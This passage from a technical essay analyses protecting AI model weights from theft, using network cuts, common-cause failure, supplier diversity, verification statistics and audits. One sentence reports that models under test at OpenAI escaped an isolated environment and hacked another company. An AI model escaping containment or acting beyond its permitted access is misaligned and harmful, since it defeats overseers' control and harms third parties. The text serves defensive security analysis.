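| 0% | 4.9% | 0.08% | 62-fold |
| 10% | 4.5% | 0.16% | 28-fold |
| 50% | 3.0% | 0.52% | 5.7-fold |
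| 100% | 1.0% | 1.0% | none |

A common cause also limits what better controls can achieve. Making every control ten times more reliable would make a breach a hundred times less likely if the controls failed independently, but only about 15 times less likely with β at 10%. The common cause would then account for 94% of the remaining risk. Adding layers wouldn't remove the common-cause risk if the same cause defeated them too.

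Nuclear engineers can estimate these shares from records. O'Connor and Mosleh write in *Extending the Alpha Factor Model* that the widely used alpha-factor model relies on the observed ratio between independent and common-cause failures, and that the US nuclear regulator keeps a database for it. AI developers have no such public database for the controls around their weights, so the 10% above is only an assumption.

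The bigger difficulty is that a thief chooses what to attack, whereas pumps fail by accident. A thief who learns that all nine controls depend on one login service will attack that service. A β estimated from accidental failures, even from a good record of them, could therefore be much too low for a deliberate attack.

### Which controls should share a supplier?

The beta-factor model puts all the controls in one group, but a developer can choose which ones have something in common. Take an extreme case, in which all the controls from one supplier always fail together, with a 1% chance, and different suppliers' products fail independently:

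| Who supplies the controls | Breach probability |
|---|---|
| Nine suppliers, one for each control | 0.08% |
| One supplier for the first layer, another for the second | 0.01% |
| One supplier for all nine | 1% |
| One supplier for the research network's five controls, another for the other four | 2% |

Using two suppliers can be a hundred times better than using one, or twice as bad, depending on how the developer divides the work between them. If the developer divides it by layer, both suppliers have to fail before anything gets out, but if the developer divides it by route, either supplier's failure opens at least one complete route.

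The layered arrangement even does better than nine suppliers, because all the controls within a layer then fail together. Real products from one supplier won't always fail together, but the developer doesn't need them to. If the two layers fail independently, each route is open with probability 0.01%. By Boole's inequality, the probability that at least one of the eight routes is open then can't exceed 0.08%, however much the controls within a layer have in common. The developer therefore needs differences between the layers rather than as many suppliers as possible everywhere.

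### Finding what the layers share

To find out what connects the layers, a developer can list everything that could open each control if it failed or if a thief took it over. That includes the identity provider through which administrators log in, the administrators themselves, the firmware (a device's built-in software), the cloud company that runs the machine, and the build system that compiles and installs its code. For the example network, the list might include these entries:

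| Shared element | Controls that depend on it | What one fault opens |
|---|---|---|
| Identity provider | T–R, C–R, I–R, R–L, R–E | All six routes through the research network |
| Administrator | I–P, P–outside | The route through the API gateway |
| Firmware | T–R, C–R, I–R, C–B | No complete route |
| Cloud provider | B–outside, P–outside | No complete route |
| Build system | C–B, R–L | No complete route |

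The identity provider and the administrator are the urgent problems. The build system is less urgent even though it serves both layers, because no route crosses both C–B and R–L. But a thief who compromised the build system and the firmware together could take weights from the training cluster through the research network to a laptop.

Thiergart and colleagues propose weight enclaves whose accelerators accept only firmware that the manufacturer has signed. They note that someone who could modify this firmware could disable memory isolation, attestation and encrypted data paths. All three protections therefore depend on who can sign the manufacturer's firmware.

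Only faults that open a link belong on the list. If a gateway passes no data when it loses power, a power cut also stops the thief. Engineers call this failing closed. When gateways fail closed, a fault they share interrupts service instead of allowing theft.

### Label cuts and hedge cuts

On a large map, a computer has to search for dangerous combinations. The mapmaker can draw one copy of each controlled link for every element its control depends on, and label each copy with that element's name. A fault in an element opens all the copies with its label. The smallest number of faults that can open a complete route is then the smallest number of different labels on any path from the weights to the outside. In the table above, one fault is enough to open a complete route.

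This search is NP-hard. *On Efficient Data Transfers Across Geographically Dispersed Datacenters* (2019) proves this with a path of many stages, where each stage has parallel links with different labels. Crossing every stage with as few labels as possible is the set cover problem again.

The defender's corresponding problem, called a label cut, is to find the smallest set of elements that would keep every route closed as long as they all held. If one product controlled all five links of the first layer and depended on nothing else, the smallest label cut would have one element, even though the smallest ordinary cut has four links. The developer could then concentrate on protecting that product.

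Zhang and Tang (2019), in *Minimum Label s-t Cut has Large Integrality Gaps*, trace the label cut to work on attack graphs by Jha and colleagues and to the study of virtual networks, where one broken cable can take down several connections that look separate on the map. The best guarantee they cite is a label cut within a constant multiple of √(m/k) times the smallest, where m is the number of links in the map and k is the size of the smallest label cut. With 10,000 links and a smallest cut of four, √(m/k) is 50, before multiplying by the constant.

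The integer programs from the earlier section on AND and OR steps can also give weak lower bounds. Suppose a single route has 100 links that all depend on the same element. The developer has to protect one element, but a simple program that allows fractions can count a hundredth of that element 100 times and give a lower bound of 0.01. Counting each element only once per route fixes this case, but Zhang and Tang prove that the gap between the bound and the true answer can still grow almost as fast as the cube root of the number of links.

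Researchers also study groups of links that fail together, called hedges, without fixing which two points to separate. A hedge cut is the smallest number of hedges whose removal splits the network into two parts (Wang and Wang, 2026, *The Complexity of Weak Partition Connectivity in Hedgegraphs*). One known algorithm takes time that doubles with each additional hedge in the cut but otherwise grows moderately with the size of the network, so a cut of ten hedges multiplies the work by about a thousand, which is manageable. *Fixed-Parameter Tractability of Hedge Cut* (2024) calls the problem's complexity "quite curious". The problem has algorithms that are only slightly slower than the usual standard for a fast method. Such problems normally turn out to have a fast method, but under a standard assumption this one does not.

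A developer has to fix the two points, because the weights are in known places and the thief wants them outside. With both points fixed, the problem is NP-hard even if every hedge has just two links, according to *Hedgegraph Polymatroids* (2025). Splitting a network into many isolated parts is also hard, and *Minimum Label k-Cut on Planar Graphs* (Wang and Wang, 2026) shows that this remains true for very simple maps on which each label appears at most twice.

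These results matter less to a developer with a few dozen shared elements. With 40 elements, there are 40 single faults, 780 pairs and 9,880 triples. A computer can open the affected links for each of these 10,700 combinations and check whether the weights can get out. If no combination lets them out, a thief needs at least four separate faults, provided the list of elements is complete.

### Do different designs fail independently?

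Separate elements can still fail together if their builders made the same mistake. *Edge-Colored Graphs with Applications To Homogeneous Faults* (2012) gives the example of a computer worm that disables every router of one brand. Using two brands keeps that worm from disabling all the routers, but the two brands could still share a flaw.

The best-known test of this comes from software. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the system uses the majority output. Its reliability depends on the programs failing on different inputs. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) had 27 students at two US universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before all 27 ran on the same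 million test cases.

Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99% of the time. If the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed on the same test about 127 times, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). This happened 1,255 times, and eight programs failed together in two of the tests.

About half of the faults involved more than one program. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because of rounding. Others considered only one of the two angles at which three points lie on a straight line. Working at different universities didn't prevent this, since every shared fault analysed by then involved programs from both. The most experienced real-time programmer made several of the same mistakes as others.

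Algirdas Avizienis, a leading proponent of N-version programming, and his former students objected that the programming had been casual and the testing inadequate, and that a more rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that their programs failed less often than those in the critics' experiments, wherever the critics had published failure rates. The critics had also counted identical faults, but independence depends on whether programs fail on the same input, which different faults can cause.

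Knight and Leveson have the stronger argument, mainly because of a later experiment led by NASA. Four universities produced 20 programs using a method closely related to the critics' own, one of the critics took part, and the results again ruled out independence. The experiments don't prove that no process could produce independent failures, but nobody in the dispute had demonstrated one.

Voting still reduced failures nearly twentyfold in the 1986 experiment. A single program failed on 0.07% of inputs on average, and a majority of three failed on about 0.004%. If the programs had failed independently, the majority would have failed on about 0.0001%.

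AI has made such experiments easier to repeat. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the same specification to AI coding agents and tested the 48 programs that passed the entry test. Two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with 115 expected. Many of the agents had made the same geometrical mistake, in several programming languages. Taking the majority of three programs reduced the average number of failures per million tests from 387 to 131. Much of this improvement came from outvoting one bad program that caused more than half of the failures. The other 47 programs averaged 173 failures per million tests.

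*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested programs written by twelve models, most of them small or now outdated, on 224 problems. Voting among three or five programs gave 43–44% of the improvement it would have given if the programs had failed independently. When one model wrote all the programs, the share fell below 30%. Asking for unconventional solutions made almost no difference. This is a warning for a developer whose own model writes or reviews the software in both layers, because both layers then depend on the same model.

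The studies tested programs on generated inputs, but a thief looks for the one input that gets past both controls. In the 1986 experiment, 36 of the 162 possible pairs with one program from each university failed together on at least one of the million tests. Nogueira and colleagues also found that failures overlapped more on edge cases, such as the largest permitted inputs, where an attacker would naturally look. The overall failure rates could therefore make two diverse controls look safer than they would be against a thief.

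Testing won't show whether very reliable controls fail independently. If two controls each fail once in 10,000 attempts and their failures are independent, they will fail together once in 100 million attempts, so a developer would need hundreds of millions of attempts to check. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, conclude that experiments can't justify the assumption of independence for software that has to be extremely reliable.

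A system can still make use of disagreements between different programs. According to Knight and Leveson, Swedish State Railways used two separately written programs to control signals around Gothenburg, and the lights turned red if the results differed. Two different gateways could likewise release data only if both approved it. A thief would then have to fool both at once, though the experiments suggest that programs fail together more often than their separate failure rates imply.

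### The rule of two encryptors

Version 0.1 of the SL5 standard, by Thiergart and colleagues, requires at least two network encryptors from different suppliers, one after the other, at every connection between two facilities. The rule follows the US National Security Agency's "Rule of Two". Someone who taps the line has to get through both layers of encryption, so a flaw in one company's firmware, hardware design or key management shouldn't be enough to expose the traffic.

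If each encryptor had a 1% chance of failing against a thief, the benefit would range from a hundredfold reduction to none:

| How the two encryptors fail | Chance that both fail |
|---|---|
| Independently | 0.01% |
| A tenth of failures from a common cause | 0.11% |
| Always together | 1% |

The draft defines "different suppliers" only as different manufacturers. Two manufacturers could still buy the same chip or build on the same encryption library. The supplier inventory that the draft requires covers only companies that sell directly to the developer, so it may leave out the maker of a chip used in both encryptors. Both encryptors must also pass the same type of official validation (FIPS 140-3, at Level 3 or above), which could miss the same flaw in both. Knight and Leveson similarly suggested that shared faults in their programs may be the ones that ordinary testing doesn't catch.

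The rule also doesn't require separate administrators, login systems or key servers for the two devices. If one engineer can reconfigure both encryptors from the same account, a thief who steals that account doesn't need a flaw in either product. A stronger rule would require different chips and code, different people in charge of each device, and separate ways of logging in and installing updates. But according to the US government guidance that the draft builds on, diversity adds complexity and can lead to mistakes and wrong settings.

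The rule of two is still worth having. A second encryptor costs little compared with a data centre, and a ninefold reduction would be valuable even if it falls well short of a hundredfold. Thiergart and colleagues don't claim that the rule is enough against a state. They also require two suppliers only for these encryptors, so the accelerators that hold readable weights inside an enclave can all come from one manufacturer and share the same firmware and flaws.

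## How much can be claimed for controls that have not been tested?

Two encryptors in a row protect a line only if both are switched on. The calculations so far assumed that every control normally works and has a small chance of failing. Ticong (2026), in *Claude Finds 493 Security Issues in Open-Source Code*, reports that the issues, spread over 25 projects, included silently disabled protections. Anyone mapping controls from the documentation would have counted each of those as working.

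A developer can avoid this mistake by calculating everything twice, once with all its controls and once with only those it has shown to work by test or proof.

### Guaranteed and hoped-for bounds

For any route from the weights to the outside, count the controls that a thief has to get past. The hoped-for bound is the lowest count on any route when every control on the map counts. The guaranteed bound is the lowest count when only verified controls do:

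guaranteed bound = min over all routes (verified controls on the route) ≤ hoped-for bound = min over all routes (all controls on the route)

Suppose the developer of the original example network has built only the inner layer and has tested four of its five controls:

| Control | Cost (staff-months) | Verified? |
|---|---|---|
| T–R | 4 | Yes |
| C–R | 6 | Yes |
| I–R | 2 | No |
| C–B | 3 | Yes |
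| I–P | 5 | Yes |

The hoped-for bound is 1, because every route crosses one control. The developer has verified 18 of the 20 staff-months of work, or 90%. But the guaranteed bound is 0, because the weights can go from the inference fleet to the research network and out through either the laptops or the proxy without crossing a verified control. A progress report that said "90% verified" would be true, but the company's board could learn almost nothing from it about whether the weights can get out.

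The gap between the intended limit and the guaranteed one can be even wider for data rates. In the redesigned network, two exits stay open, and a combined cap of 14 kbit/s would make stealing the 3.6-terabyte model take two years, even after 32-fold compression. Suppose the developer gives 4 kbit/s to the gate and 10 kbit/s to the API gateway, whose cable can carry 10 gigabits per second. If nobody has tested the gateway's cap, the guaranteed limit there is the speed of the cable, at which stealing the compressed model would take 90 seconds.

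The guaranteed bound rises above 0 once the verified controls form a cut. Finding the set of tests that achieves this with the least work is another minimum-cut problem, in which each link's capacity is the work of testing its control, and a link without a control has infinite capacity. If the developer has built both layers but tested nothing, and every test takes the same effort, it needs only four tests: R–L, R–E, and one control each on the backup and API routes. Starting from the table above, it needs only one more test, on I–R. A guaranteed bound of 2 requires testing all nine controls.

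### Links that nobody drew

Testing can't help with a link that isn't on the map. Suppose the developer hires an outside firm to evaluate a saved model, and an engineer opens a direct connection from the checkpoint store (C) to the firm. Controlling this link would take 4 staff-months, but nobody adds it to the map, so the computed minimum cut is still the same five links at 20 staff-months. Even if the developer controls all five perfectly, the weights can still go straight to the firm.

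The true minimum cut is 24 staff-months. The new link leads directly from a place that holds weights to the outside, so every cut has to include it, and the eight old routes still take at least 20 staff-months to block. A second layer doesn't help, because neither layer contains the new route's only link. A developer who had put 46 staff-months into two layers and tested all nine controls would calculate a guaranteed bound of 2, when the true bound was 0.

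Missing links can only make the computed cut too cheap, never too expensive. To see why, take any set S of points that includes the source but not the outside. The links leaving S form a cut, and

true cost of cutting around S = cost on the drawn map + cost of the missing links that leave S.

The last term can't be negative, so the true cost is at least the drawn cost for every S. The smallest true cost is therefore at least the smallest drawn cost. This also holds if the mapmaker forgot a machine, because the machine can be added to the drawn map as a point with no links, which changes none of the map's costs.

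The same reasoning applies if the numbers are capacities. Leaving out a link can only make the computed outbound rate too low, which makes the minimum time for a theft look too long. Adding the missing link can only create more routes, so a bound that counts controls per route can fall but not rise. Omissions can therefore only make the weights look safer than they are. Drawing a link that doesn't exist has the opposite effect and at worst wastes some staff time, so a mapmaker who is unsure about a link should draw it.

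In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had left an environment it considered isolated and hacked another company, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI models escaped testing environment* (2026).

A developer can get a rough idea of how many links are missing by having two teams draw the map separately. Ecologists estimate fish populations in a similar way, by marking some fish and seeing how many of them turn up in a second catch. Suppose the first team finds 40 links and the second finds 36, with 30 on both maps. The first team found 30 of the second team's 36 links, or five-sixths. If it also found five-sixths of all the links, there are 48 in total. The two maps together show 46, so about two are missing from both.

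This estimate is probably too low. It assumes that one team's chance of finding a link doesn't depend on whether the other team found it, but some links are hard for anyone to find. Two teams that work from the same network diagrams will both miss a cable that the diagrams leave out.

### What a clean test record shows

For links that are on the map, a developer can test a control by repeatedly trying to send a harmless dummy file past it. If the control lets through a share p of such attempts, and the attempts are independent, the chance that it stops all of n attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. Suppose it stops 300 out of 300. Setting

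(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05

gives p ≈ 1%. If the true failure rate were higher than that, fewer than one in twenty such series of tests would end without a bypass. Statisticians would say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 1%. A handy approximation for this limit is 3/n.

Five controls need more evidence than one because each limit has up to a 5% chance of being wrong, so the chance that at least one of the five is wrong could be as high as 25%. To bring this back to 5%, the developer can allow each limit only a 1% chance of being wrong. The equation becomes (1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.01, and the limit for each control rises to 1.52%. By Boole's inequality, the chance that at least one of the five controls fails is then at most 5 × 1.52%, or about 7.6%.

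| Clean trials per control | Limit for one control (95% confidence) | Summed limit for five controls (95% confidence jointly) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | None below 100% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 71% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 7.6% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.77% |

Even 1,500 trials without a failure don't quite support the 5% limit, which came from assuming that each control in the inner layer fails 1% of the time.

From the same record, the developer can claim a much lower limit of about 1% for the whole layer if the trials of different controls are independent of each other and the developer decides beforehand to claim a limit only if all 1,500 trials are clean. If the five failure rates add up to s, the chance of a clean record is at most e^(−300s), which drops below 5% once s exceeds 1%. The 7.6% figure needs neither condition, and if one control fails a trial, the limits for the other four remain valid.

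A single bypass in 300 trials raises that control's limit from 1% to about 1.6%. The team will presumably fix the flaw, but then it has to restart the count, because the earlier trials tested a different version of the control. It also has to restart the count after any large update.

The first trial is often the most useful, because a control that somebody has switched off lets everything through and a single attempt exposes it. Frequent small tests are therefore good at catching disabled protections, wrong settings and forgotten exceptions. They also limit how long such a fault can go unnoticed. If the developer tests a control once a year, it could be off for almost a year before anyone notices, and a thief could send the 32-fold compressed model from the earlier example over a one-gigabit line in only 15 minutes.

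### Why a chosen attack is not a random trial

The 1% limit describes attempts like the tester's. A thief will look for an attempt that the tester didn't make.

Suppose there are 10,000 ways to format a transfer, and a gateway stops all but one of them. A tester who picks formats at random measures a failure rate of 0.01%, and has a 97% chance of seeing no bypass in 300 trials. A thief who knows the one format that works gets through every time. The developer would like to know how likely a thief is to find that format, and no number of random trials measures this. (More trials do make it likelier that the tester finds it first. A clean record of 30,000 trials would be unusual for this gateway.)

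Tests by skilled people come closer to a real attack because the testers, like attackers, choose what to try. Anthropic employs outside penetration testers, who simulate attacks to check that its safeguards work in practice and to find weaknesses it has overlooked. But their attempts aren't independent, so the formula no longer applies. If one team tries 300 variations on the same few ideas, the last 290 may add very little to the first ten.

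The testing team may also be much weaker than the thief. Five testers working for a month put in five staff-months, while the 1,000 attackers that the SL5 draft assumes would put in 24,000 over two years. If the testers fail to get in, that is decent evidence that the control would stop criminal groups of similar size and skill, but weak evidence that it would stop an intelligence agency. It makes sense to record a control as verified against a specific class of attacker, since the map also depends on that class.

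Limits on data rates are easier to test than controls that have to recognise an attack. A tester can send as much data as possible through a capped line and measure what comes out the other end. If the cap depends on a component that physically can't go faster, even a clever sender can't exceed it. Confirming that a cable is missing is easier still, because someone can inspect the connection. There is no comparable test for a classifier that has to tell weights from ordinary traffic, since nobody can list all the ways to disguise the weights.

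### Counting the flaws a thief would need

A zero-day vulnerability is a flaw that the defenders don't know about, so they have had zero days to fix it. Many researchers considered the risk from such flaws unmeasurable, because software flaws are less predictable than hardware faults. In *k-Zero Day Safety*, Wang, Jajodia and colleagues (2013) proposed counting how many different zero-day vulnerabilities an attacker would need to reach a particular target. This number, k, doesn't depend on an estimate of how likely each flaw is.

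Albanese, Jajodia and colleagues explain in *An Efficient Approach to Assessing the Risk of Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* that a higher k means better protection, because one attacker is less likely to have several unknown flaws that are all available at the same time and all apply to the same network.

Suppose that every control in the example network works as designed and can be defeated only through an unknown flaw in its software. With one layer, k is 1. Adding a second layer built from different products raises k to 2, but if C–R and R–L run the same product, one flaw opens both and k is still 1. So k here is the smallest number of different products on any route. Finding it is the same search for shared elements as in the previous section, with products as the labels. Albanese and colleagues note that calculating k exactly is intractable in general, but it is manageable for a few dozen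 products.

The measure needs a complete attack graph, which Albanese and colleagues call an unfortunate assumption because such graphs are hard to generate. If the evaluator's link were missing from the map, the developer would calculate a k of 2 for its two layers. The true k is 0, because a thief already in the checkpoint store can use an open connection without any unknown flaw. An untested control also adds nothing to k if it turns out to be switched off. The safe calculation therefore counts only verified controls, as the guaranteed bound does.

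Some routes need no software flaw. For example, a bribed administrator can open a link with a valid account. The value of k can't measure how hard it is to bribe someone, and a high k doesn't make bribery harder.

The protection a given k provides depends on how rare zero-day vulnerabilities are, and AI has made them easier to find. Anthropic and about 50 partners used Claude Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 serious flaws in important software within a month, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic warns Claude Mythos Preview finds bugs faster than developers can patch*. The model found flaws faster than people could check and fix them. Reviewers checked 1,752 of the flaws it had rated serious in open-source software and found that about 91% were real, though only 62% were as serious as it had estimated.

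Suppose a thief has a 1% chance of knowing of a usable flaw in any one product, independently of the others. Needing two flaws instead of one cuts the thief's chance a hundredfold, from 1% to 0.01%. If better tools raise the 1% to 30%, needing two flaws cuts the chance only from 30% to 9%. The developer can use the same tools to find and fix the flaws first, so the 30% isn't a forecast. But a k of 2 calculated before such tools existed may give much less protection now.

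Components that other controls rely on can also have unknown flaws. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) describes one in Caliptra, a root of trust, which is the component that checks a chip's firmware before letting it run. The flaw was in the update process and could have allowed unverified firmware to run. Confidential computing depends on attestation, which is only as reliable as the component that does the checking.

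### What a clean code review shows

A developer can have a model read a control's code instead of attacking the control from outside. The tests that uncovered the Caliptra flaw included a benchmark that helps show how much confidence a clean result justifies. Anthropic gave its models old versions of four open-source programs with 21 known bugs. All were logic bugs, in which software breaks a rule it should always follow. Each model had three attempts at each bug, and a find counted only if the model's input made the old version behave differently from the repaired one.

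| Method (Claude Mythos 5) | Bugs found from the code alone | Bugs found when also told the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Code review by an AI agent | 11 of 21 | 20 of 21 |
| Informal correctness proofs | 8 of 21 | 21 of 21 |

The agent missed almost half of the bugs when it had only the code. The newer Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15 of the 21. A gateway may well have a flaw even if such a review finds none.

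The results in the right-hand column are more encouraging, because models found nearly everything once they knew which rule the code was supposed to follow. For a control on model weights, the developer can often write that rule down, for example "no data leaves except through this queue, at no more than this rate". Writing the rule takes little work compared with building the control, and this evidence suggests it could make a review much more reliable.

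These results may overstate how well the models find bugs, because newer models remembered some of the bugs from their training data. When asked about the bugs without seeing any code, Claude Opus 5 and later models recalled at least eight of the ten that were public by the end of 2024. Nine of the 21 bugs were not recognised by any model, and Mythos 5.2 found five of those nine from the code alone. The programs were also ordinary software, such as a database and compression tools, and a model could do better or worse on a gateway designed to resist thieves.

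### Exceptions, fixes and exfiltration tests

Public evidence about the controls at frontier developers is limited, and most of it comes from the developers. In its May 2025 document, Anthropic listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" as a step it was still taking. It also wanted better metrics for resolving exceptions on time, and to treat risks sooner after they appeared.

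An exception is a company's permission for a person or program to skip a rule. For instance, an automated job that has to read the weights at night might be allowed to run without a second person's approval. On the map, such an exception is a link that bypasses the control, and a single one can reduce the guaranteed bound to 0. Most large companies have exceptions, and Anthropic deserves some credit for mentioning its own. But it didn't say how many there were or where they were, so an outsider can't tell whether any of them led to the weights.

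The document also says that outside auditors examined the initial design of the new controls and made important suggestions. A design audit is a check on whether the controls would be enough if they worked, so it is relevant to the hoped-for bound. The penetration tests and simulated attacks are relevant to the guaranteed bound, but Anthropic did not publish the number of attempts or the success rate.

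Mathur reports that Anthropic had found and fixed 18,000 security issues by November 2026. This is evidence that Anthropic is looking hard, but also that its systems had contained many issues its existing checks hadn't caught. The figure doesn't measure how serious the issues were or how many remain. If only one in a thousand had let someone past a control protecting the weights, there would have been 18 such holes.

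Birchtree's *AI thinks different*, a blog post about the figure, argues that Mythos found thousands more flaws in software from many companies that already had formal audits, their own red teams and bug bounties. The post gives no source for the numbers at other companies, but its main point agrees with Amodei's remark that 18,000 is typical of the industry. A certificate from before these scans is therefore weak evidence that a control has no serious flaws.

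The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues adopts a control from a US government catalogue that requires an organisation to prevent exfiltration and to test this by actually trying to get data out. The catalogue leaves the frequency of these tests blank, and the draft doesn't fill it in. With one trial per test, a developer that tests every day collects 300 trials in about ten months, while one that tests every quarter needs 75 years.

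Thiergart and colleagues also want developers to test a sample of AI accelerators before accepting a delivery. The tests check that the host can't read protected memory, that attestation produces valid proofs, and that the chip rejects unsigned firmware. If 300 randomly chosen chips pass, the developer can be 95% confident that at most about 1% of the delivery is defective. A delivery of 100,000 chips could still include nearly 1,000 defective ones, and a thief may need only one that holds a copy of the weights. Sampling works better against a design flaw because every chip shares it, but only if the tests look for that flaw.

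### What outside auditors could add

An outside auditor with access to a company's systems could check much of this, including what the December 2026 security ratings had to judge without such access. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed in December to hire one by the end of the month. According to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, the auditor's job is "to monitor model safety". The companies also committed to minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by then.

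Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that these commitments are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish. The controls the White House described are meant to stop models from accessing computer systems in unexpected ways. This overlaps with protecting the weights from theft by a model, but an auditor could complete the audit without testing whether a person could steal the weights.

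The most useful things to give an auditor of weight security would be the map, the list of exceptions, and the date and result of every control's last test. The auditor could calculate the guaranteed bound from these and publish it without revealing the map. Someone would also have to search for missing links, because an auditor who checks only the company's own list won't find links the company left out.

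Illinois will require outside audits of large frontier developers from January 2028. These audits will check whether a company follows its own safety plan, but not whether the plan is any good, according to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*. An audit could reveal that a company never switched on a control it had promised. But if the plan overlooks a connection such as the one to the outside evaluator, the company could pass the audit with that connection still open.
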